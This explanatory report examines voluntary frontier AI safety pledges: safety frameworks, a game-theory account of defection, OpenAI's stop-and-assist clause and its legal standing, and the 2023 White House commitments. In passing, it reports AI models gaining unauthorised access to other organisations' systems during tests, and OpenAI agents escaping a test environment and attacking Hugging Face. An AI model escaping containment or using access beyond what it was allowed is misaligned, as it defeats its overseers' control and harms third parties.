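# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and defection under competitive pressure

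## Voluntary safety pledges and the pressure to break them

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to do something that the law did not require at the time. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence have made such promises since 2018, when OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Leading companies made commitments to the White House in 2023 and further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a dozen have published their own safety policies. Most of these promises require precautions that slow a company down or cost it money, while its rivals may not take the same precautions.

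Observers disagree about how well companies have kept their promises. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The nonprofit has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its worries, so they are not neutral. But they based their grades largely on published policies and disclosures.

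### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term is awkward to define in law because the frontier moves as models improve. According to the National Law Review, California counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and imposes the heaviest duties if the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A state department must review the definitions annually.

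A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. The central promise is that the company will add safeguards or halt if a model reaches a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, if a model could help create dangerous biological weapons, the company had to strengthen its protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares 12 companies'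 policies and includes conditions for halting deployment in its list of elements.

### What a safeguard costs

An alignment tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up by taking a safety precaution. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the main forms it takes. Testing a system and studying its likely effects takes people and money that could have gone into finishing it sooner. Some precautions make the product worse, as a speed limit does to a self-driving car. Others mean giving up a product altogether, such as a lucrative facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties. A developer that takes precautions may also lose the advantage of reaching the market first, which can let a company tie in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else. Askell and colleagues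 note that this advantage is not guaranteed, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and often do better. The pressure to cut corners is weaker where being first is worth little.

Keeping a safety commitment also takes a good deal of routine work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) what it took to stop people from tricking the company's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to fit classifiers (programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out) into the systems that serve customers, then keep them cheap to run and up to date. Other staff handled complaints about false alarms, ruled on customers' requests for exemptions, and worked with partner firms to get the same classifiers running there. Karnofsky credits the framework with getting this work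 done but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic (2026) reported that it could adopt these safeguards alone. It activated them in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. It was much less confident about meeting the later levels, which it thought might be impossible without collective action. Its example was RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research institute itself describes as "currently not possible". On this account, a pledge becomes harder to keep just as models become dangerous enough for it to matter.

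### Why a company ties its own hands

One reason for a company to accept such costs and promise a safeguard in advance, rather than decide at the time, is that other people have to deal with it before they can see how it will behave. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) remarks that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. Without it, a corporation could make no believable promise, and nobody would lend to it. A safety pledge can similarly give researchers choosing an employer, customers choosing a supplier and governments deciding whether to legislate a reason to trust the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company's framework bound them to a mast. He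 complains that these employees gained a social licence to work there from a promise that did not last.

A pledge may also be meant to influence legislators. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, said it hoped voluntary policies would inform later laws. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, because the published promise looks the same in either case.

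Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's safety framework would encourage rivals to write their own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic credits its own example, but the timing alone does not show how much of the change Anthropic caused.

Finally, a company may want to bind itself, restricting its later choices now because it expects to be tempted. In an essay on self-command, Schelling (1980) mentions a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 in the morning and served nothing else at noon. People ordered soon after breakfast, when food tempted them least, and could not change their orders once they were hungry. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) wrote, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." Anthropic had something like this in mind when it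 described its framework as an internal forcing function, which would establish safeguards as a launch requirement before a launch was near. Unlike the diners, however, a company that publishes a pledge can usually change it later.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers agreed in public that AI development should slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory have slowed at any time, but that competition, profit, planned share offerings and a White House anxious to stay ahead of China all pushed the other way. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety frameworks once the frameworks became inconvenient. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they reasoned that the investors and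 computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

### Two developers and one safeguard

This pressure affects even companies that would both prefer to be careful. In a simple example, two developers can each keep or drop a safeguard. The table shows illustrative earnings for one developer, depending on what its rival does. The same figures apply to the rival.

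| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | 10 | 4 |
| Developer drops it | 14 | 6 |

If the rival keeps the safeguard, the developer earns 10 by keeping it and 14 by dropping it. If the rival drops it, the developer earns 4 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. The developer therefore earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both drop it and earn 6 each, although both would have earned 10 had they kept it. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they expect close competition between front-runners to make it worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, describes the same mechanism. It treats safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, so when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a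 commercial reason to follow.

Suppose both developers now pledge to keep the safeguard, and breaking the pledge carries a penalty *p*, in lost customers, departing staff or a fine. If the rival keeps its pledge, a developer earns 14 − *p* by dropping the safeguard and 10 by keeping it, so *p* must be at least 4 to deter it from dropping the safeguard. If the rival has already dropped the safeguard, the developer earns 6 − *p* by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it, so a penalty of 2 is enough. The penalty must be larger when the rival keeps its pledge because the developer then gains more by breaking its own.

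Now suppose the developer has fallen behind and could catch up if it alone dropped the safeguard. Dropping it would now earn the developer 18 instead of 14, while keeping it would still earn 10, so the penalty *p* must reach 8. Under the same pledge, a penalty of 5 would have been enough to deter the developer when it was level with its rival, but is too small now that it trails.

In older industries, much of *p* comes from outside the companies. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulators, courts and customers have already made safety failures expensive. A purely voluntary pledge has to rely mostly on reputation.

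### Five forms of defection

A company defects from a pledge when it stops doing what the pledge requires. In the example, the company either keeps the safeguard or drops it, and everyone can see which. Actual agreements are seldom so clear, and Askell and colleagues warn that others may have no bright line between defecting and not defecting to respond to. This can make a penalty less likely, because nobody punishes a breach if they cannot see it or agree that it happened.

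Imagine a company that has promised to have an outside laboratory test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and to publish the results. It could defect in any of these ways:

- Open breach: the company releases a model without the test and admits it.
- Quiet non-fulfilment: the company never publishes the results and does not mention them again.
- Narrow reading: the company calls its next model an "update", and so not a new model at all.
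- Use of an escape clause: the pledge lapses if a competitor releases an untested model, a competitor does so, and the company skips its own test.
- Rewriting: a month before a launch, the company changes "will test" to "aims to test".

A company that openly breaks its pledge is the most exposed to the full penalty. The other forms of defection let it drop the safeguard with a smaller penalty. A company that uses an escape clause, however, may be doing exactly what its pledge allows, and there is a serious argument for including one. When METR first proposed frameworks of this kind, it feared that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested some flexibility, on condition that a company invoking the clause would tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. But this flexibility makes a pledge less credible.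 Schelling, writing about threats, observed that any loophole the other side can see weakens a commitment before anyone has used it.

### The dispute over rewriting

People who agree on most of the facts disagree about whether rewriting a pledge amounts to breaking it. The argument intensified in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its safety framework with a version that no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

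Karnofsky argues that revising a commitment can be an honest correction. Because AI changes quickly, he says, a company that fixes its future conduct in detail may end up bound to measures that do little for safety, with staff following the letter of a rule whose purpose they no longer see. He wants it to be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", but he opposes a general presumption against change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the document and called it a living one. Karnofsky pushed for the revision, so he is defending his own work, but Williams and Freund reached a similar view from outside after a rather negative first reaction. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option to a commitment that the company would not follow in practice.

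Mowshowitz holds that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, in some cases when deciding whether to support the company. He also thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early, and he does not ask it to pause merely because it once said it would. But he argues that a good reason for breaking a promise does not remove the obligation to those who trusted it, and that each broken promise gives governments, rival laboratories and the public less reason to trust the next one.

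The dispute is therefore more about what the old wording led people to expect than about whether the revision was wise. Rewriting a commitment is defection in a descriptive sense, because the company no longer has to do what it promised. How blameworthy this is depends on the circumstances. A company has a much better claim to be making an honest correction if it changes a rule long before the rule would constrain it, explains why, and adopts a demanding replacement than if it edits the text just before a launch.

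### Four questions to ask of a pledge

To judge how much a pledge binds a company, it helps to ask what exactly the company promised, what it had to give up to keep the promise, who could check whether it did, and who could release it from the promise.

Exact wording matters because it is hard to show that someone has broken a vague promise. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", which leaves no reliable way to measure compliance. He proposes tying the bargain to something observable, even if the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Capability thresholds are limits of this kind, but they have turned out to be less clear than their designers hoped. Anthropic found that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it could not determine from its tests whether they had crossed it.

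What a company gives up to keep a pledge matters, because it may promise something it would have done anyway. Keeping such a promise is no evidence that it would keep a harder one. In the example, such a company would gain nothing by dropping the safeguard, so a penalty would have no gain to offset.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their White House commitments and concluded that future pledges need clear definitions and some mechanism for public verification. Without such a mechanism, a company can quietly fail to fulfil a pledge and face almost no consequences.

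Schelling asks what a friend should do after promising to restrain someone who, once tempted, releases the friend from that promise. If the friend may then let go, the arrangement was worth little. Under most AI pledges, a company doesn't need to persuade anyone to release it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that no forum exists where they must justify their safety decisions.

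## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory with no products to sell. It wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Commentators call this the stop-and-assist clause, or sometimes merge-and-assist. The programmer Simon Willison checked archived copies of the charter and found the text unchanged since at least March 2019.

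The clause is meant to give the leading project more time. Suppose that project is three months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the next developer. It can spend up to three months on extra safety work before OpenAI catches up, or up to six if OpenAI stops competing. But if another developer is also only three months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader no extra time, although OpenAI's staff and computers might still help. The clause therefore suits a race between two projects much better than a crowded one.

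Standing down would be consistent with OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve this. Greg Brockman, its president, once said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the remark in arguing that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. Yet OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, so it planned to stay near the front of the race and then give up its position when that position was most valuable.

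OpenAI has cited the clause as a reason to trust it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap disappeared when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI also has far more money to lose now by keeping the promise. By March 2026 investors, who were paying for a company that competes, valued it at $852 billion, and it was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner.

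### Conditions that only OpenAI can judge

The charter does not define "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that the other project must share OpenAI's mission, but most leading developers profess some version of that mission.

"Safety-conscious" is no easier to apply. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because, as The Information reported, Dario and Daniela Amodei left senior posts at OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the technology's pace and possible dangers. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had faulted both Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weakening their pledges, and Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI could cite either as grounds for continuing to compete, so its obligation weakens whenever a rival lowers its standards.

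The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" could apply either when a rival gets close while OpenAI is still some distance away, or when both are close and the rival looks likely to finish first. The second situation is the dangerous one that OpenAI described, but it is also where OpenAI would find it easiest to believe it could still win.

The two-year trigger is loose, because OpenAI wrote that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success. A rival with a 60% chance would not automatically qualify, and OpenAI could decide to help one with a 30% chance. OpenAI also did not specify what it would do once the trigger was met. Stopping competing could mean ending all training of new models, or only withholding models above some level of capability while continuing to sell the rest. Assistance could mean lending staff, handing over computing power or sharing safety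 research, and the rival would have to want it.

OpenAI makes all these judgements itself. The charter names no outside arbiter and sets no date for reviewing how close rivals are to building AGI. OpenAI does not have to publish its assessment, and a rival that believed it met every condition could not demand assistance.

Microsoft had a financial reason to argue about what counted as AGI, because OpenAI said in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. That arrangement was separate from the charter, and its AGI clause apparently ended in April 2026, according to Willison. No company has a similar stake in making OpenAI honour the charter.

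### Has the trigger been met?

The argument that OpenAI should already have stood down works only if a particular rival is more likely than not to build AGI within two years, is ahead of OpenAI, and is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

The premise about timing is the easiest to defend. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The start of 2028 was then about 13 months away, so if Minimal AGI counts as AGI in the charter's sense, Legg's estimate easily meets the two-year test.

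His co-founder Demis Hassabis was a little more cautious. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that in October he expected AGI within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine and gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. Two to three years from October 2026 is October 2028 to October 2029, so Hassabis expects AGI at the very end of the two-year window or after it. That doesn't imply a better-than-even chance of AGI within the window.

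Both men help run a company that sells AI, so one might suspect them of optimism. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected too little progress. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. If the same proportion held for Legg's 13 months, Minimal AGI would arrive in 13 to 39 months, possibly after the two-year window. This is a rough check, since Todd did not test forecasts that long. It suggests taking both forecasts seriously without treating either as conclusive.

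OpenAI also defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, whereas Hassabis defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. An AI might do most paid work well and still fail that test, so a company that wanted to delay triggering the commitment could adopt the more demanding standard.

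The premise about a particular rival is much harder to establish. Legg and Hassabis were forecasting when AGI would arrive, regardless of who built it, whereas the clause concerns one project's chance of success. To see how much these can differ, suppose OpenAI and two rivals are equally placed, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the three builds AGI within two years. The figures below are illustrative.

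| | Developers are far apart | Developers are close together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one builds AGI within two years | 65% | 65% |
| A given rival builds it first | 22% | 22% |
| A given rival builds it within two years, first or not | 22% | 60% |

When the developers are far apart, the winner finishes long before anyone else, so each has about a third of the 65%, which leaves both rivals well below the 50% trigger. To reach it, one rival would need more than three quarters of the total, which would make it by far the most likely winner.

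When the developers are close together, one success means the others will probably follow within months. In this case, each of the two rivals has a 60% chance of building AGI in the window, so both meet the suggested trigger. But OpenAI has the same chance, so it is not obviously behind, and the clause provides no way to choose which rival to assist. Late 2026 looks more like this case. The ranking of the leading models changes from one release to the next, and no test has produced an agreed leader.

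Not For Private Gain reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Time he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, OpenAI may get there before any rival, in which case the clause would never apply. This forecast comes from the head of the company that would have to stand down, and it shows how a short timeline can make the clause urgent but also support a decision to keep competing.

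Another possible objection is that antitrust law would limit what the case-by-case agreements could contain. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to stop competing, and a merger of two leading AI developers would face review. But OpenAI could still decide alone to stop training more capable models, and sharing safety research need not restrain trade. The legal limits are a good reason for OpenAI to prepare early, for example by asking regulators which forms of assistance they would accept.

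On this evidence, the trigger had not clearly been met by December 2026. AGI within two years was a reasonable forecast, but nobody had shown that a qualifying rival was ahead and more likely than not to succeed. But uncertainty about who leads may last until somebody builds AGI, so if OpenAI waited for agreement, it would probably never stand down.

### The merger contacts of November 2023

OpenAI has come close to joining forces with a rival once, in November 2023, when directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after the board fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, described the contacts in a deposition that became public two years later. According to The Information, he testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", and the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

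The talks quickly collapsed. Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles", which the Marketing AI Institute thinks probably involved the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. He recalled that Helen Toner, then a board member, had suggested the deal and that other directors were much more supportive of it than he was. Toner publicly denied arranging the board's call with Anthropic and disputed his account of the other directors' views.

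This somewhat resembled the arrangement in the charter, since OpenAI would have combined with a company founded on safety concerns, but the reasons were quite different. Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour that included problems with "honesty and candor" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. According to the reported testimony, the contacts arose from the crisis over Altman's dismissal, not from any finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

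The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to assist a rival than of OpenAI's willingness to do it. The directors who fired Altman were unusually ready to act against the company's commercial interests, and Anthropic was interested at first, but the deal still failed. A board that invoked the clause in a real race would have to sort out larger investments under more time pressure, unless someone had worked out the terms beforehand.

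### A duty to publish the charter

The clause gained some legal standing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit kept control. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, could have objected to the restructuring. He agreed not to in return for a list of commitments, after negotiations that *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes as extensive.

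Those undertakings are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under point 4, the new public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the charter, which describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reads this as requiring the PBC to adopt the charter's principles, and lists a similar term in OpenAI's agreement with Delaware.

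That reading has decent support. The words "will use" describe future conduct, and the Attorney General stated that he was relying on OpenAI's representations. It would be odd for a regulator to negotiate the publication of principles that the company was free to ignore. The memorandum also lets him take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

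The narrower reading fits the grammar better. The corporation undertakes to publish a document, and the words about using the principles only describe that document. The parties wrote more directly where they wanted to restrict the corporation's decisions. Point 8 requires a provision that governs what directors may consider, and point 11 preserves a committee's power to halt releases.

The operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company stated that the mission and the charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. A director deciding whether to stop competing could have relied on that sentence if an investor objected. Point 4 of the memorandum contains no comparable statement.

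It is also unclear whether OpenAI may edit the charter. The memorandum refers to the document "as published at" a web address, which might mean the text of October 2025 or whatever text appears there later. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change of control or of the corporation's mission, but changes to the charter are not among those listed.

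Point 4 is therefore best understood as a duty to publish and, arguably, a duty to obey. Even if a court accepted the broader reading, the clause leaves every condition to OpenAI's judgement. The court might order the company to consider honestly whether those conditions had been met, but it could hardly decide which rival was value-aligned and draft the agreement between them.

Publishing a promise still has some value, because a company can face legal action for misleading statements. In November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI after its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, and alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. Boone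 (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Someone might make a similar argument about the charter if OpenAI displayed it with no intention of following it, but a promise about a future event is harder to prove misleading than a statement about safeguards already in place.

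Private parties are less likely to succeed in enforcing the promise. A rival developer is not a party to the memorandum. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its founding promises, and a federal jury sided with the company in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, though that case did not test the stop-and-assist clause.

### The new principles of April 2026

Six months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as the principles that guide its work. The stop-and-assist clause is not among them, and Altman did not explain how these principles relate to the charter.

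OpenAI's charter stayed online and still contained the clause in June 2026. Not For Private Gain found it there again in September. Taking the page down would have broken point 4 of the memorandum on any reading. Some coverage nevertheless treated the omission as a repeal, and Euronews (2026) ran a heading saying that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

The closest thing to a replacement is a sentence under "Resilience". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead or meeting any test of values. But Altman only predicts such periods, whereas the clause commits OpenAI to act. His wording also allows OpenAI to resume its own work afterwards,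 and he gives no trigger comparable to the two-year estimate.

Altman also has an argument against concentrating AGI in one project. On his blog that month, Euronews reports, he compared it to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and concluded that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. Someone who believes this has a principled reason to dislike the clause, which would combine two leading developers into one larger effort. But in 2018 OpenAI made the opposite judgement about a race late in AGI development, and it has not publicly withdrawn that judgement.

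Under "Adaptability", Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he did not say whether the stop-and-assist clause had changed. In June, the company's public policy agenda again described its work as guided by the five principles (OpenAI, 2026). If those are now the working principles and the charter remains posted only because California requires it, OpenAI has changed the pledge without announcing it. OpenAI could settle the question by saying that the charter still governs, if it does.

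### Directors, investors and the safety committee

Point 8 of the memorandum may protect the clause better than point 4 does. On safety and security issues, it requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A decision to stop competing looks like a safety decision, since the clause is under the charter's safety heading and is meant to keep safety precautions from being rushed. If point 8 applied, the directors could not cite the loss of hundreds of billions of dollars as a reason to keep competing.

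Directors could also refuse because they sincerely believe that humanity would do better if OpenAI built AGI first, and the charter's insistence on staying at the cutting edge lends this some support. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how far "safety and security" extends, so directors might also classify the decision as business strategy.

According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The memorandum defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. AGI that benefits all of humanity must presumably be reasonably safe, but directors now have to infer that requirement.

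Point 11 concerns the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said it had met no pushback. These delays are the best evidence that any of the memorandum's safety terms affects what OpenAI does, although the company has not disclosed when or why the committee acted.

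The committee can carry out only part of what the clause requires. It could keep OpenAI from competing for customers by withholding releases, but nothing in the memorandum lets it commit OpenAI's staff or computers to helping a rival.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the means to use its power. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. It also could not establish whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments before the attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some training. The coalition rated compliance with point 11 as satisfactory and with point 8 as doubtful. It gave OpenAI credit for the committee's delays and for keeping the charter online, although the coalition's members had called the restructuring a major loss for the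 public.

Most of the people who would decide whether to stop competing and assist a rival have duties to both the nonprofit and the corporation. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, the nonprofit had 11 directors after the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, and nine of them also sat on the corporation's board. Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

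The memorandum also requires an annual public report on progress towards the mission. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in the first report whether it still stands by the stop-and-assist clause and what it has done to prepare for carrying it out. At the time, OpenAI had not published a report and had said little publicly about how it views the obligation.

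## The White House commitments of 2023

OpenAI made its charter promise alone, but in 2023 the United States government got direct competitors to make the same promises at the same time. In principle, this reduces the risk that a careful company will fall behind a careless one. In May, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Elon Musk's xAI, so every signatory still had rivals that had not made the commitments.

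Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His administration also presented them as a temporary bridge to government action, saying in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation.

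### What the companies promised

The July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In practice, it asks each company to:

1. Red-team its models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, with both its own staff and outside experts. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-copying, and societal harms such as bias.
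2. Join or set up a forum where companies develop safety standards and can share information about new dangers and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models by storing them securely, limiting access to staff who need it, and running a programme to detect threats from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems, through bounties, contests or prizes.
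5. Develop watermarks or other markers for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to check whether its own system produced a particular item.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on society.
7. Support research on societal risks, empower its trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
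8. Support the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, help students and workers to benefit from AI, and help citizens understand it.

None of these commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. Under the sixth, companies agreed to report the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", but the text sets no standard of fitness. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in the report and release the model anyway. Keeping the commitments took money and staff time but never required a company to give up a lead over its rivals. Companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk until the Seoul commitments of 2024.

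### Which models, and for how long

The July text limits the commitments that mention particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This limit exempted every model then on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

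The text does not settle whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the time of each new release. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover any later model that is stronger than GPT-4 was, even if its developer is far behind the leader by then. If the frontier moves as models improve, they cover only a model that beats everything already released. A company in second place could then release one model after another without having to run any of the promised tests, as long as none of them took the lead. The fixed date is the more plausible reading, because the text lists specific models and because a model does not become safe when a rival has a better one.

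For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares each new model with the most advanced model the same company has produced. This suits companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, which were unlikely to overtake the whole industry. It still leaves out a cheaper model released below a company's flagship, however capable that model is. The September version also adds that companies need to give the listed dangers significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and that they may red-team and share information in ways consistent with their contracts. A company that had promised a customer confidentiality could presumably cite that promise as a reason to share less.

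Both versions commit companies to red-teaming and model reports only for public releases, so neither commitment covers a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The watermarking promise covers systems introduced after a company has developed a watermark, but sets no deadline for developing one.

The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count, or who would decide whether the new rules were similar enough.

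The commitments set no deadlines or penalties. The sixth requires companies to report on their models, but they don't have to report on whether they have kept the other seven. Claims Journal (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Scoring 16 companies

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, then at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, tried to check compliance from outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including two for bounties, three for the security of model weights and seven for public reporting. They then searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by 31 December 2024. They accepted only what the companies themselves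 had published, not leaks, press reports or outside tests.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this level of agreement is respectable, but the disagreements also show how much the wording of the commitments left to judgement.

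A longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* explains each score. On model-weight security, for example, the researchers assessed Anthropic as follows:

| Indicator | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protects weights with cybersecurity measures | 1 | Anthropic described two-party controls and other practices aimed at protecting weights |
| Runs an insider-threat programme | 1 | Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that such a programme exists |
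| Limits access to weights to relevant staff | 0 | The policy discusses tools for managing access, but does not specifically mention restricting access to weights |

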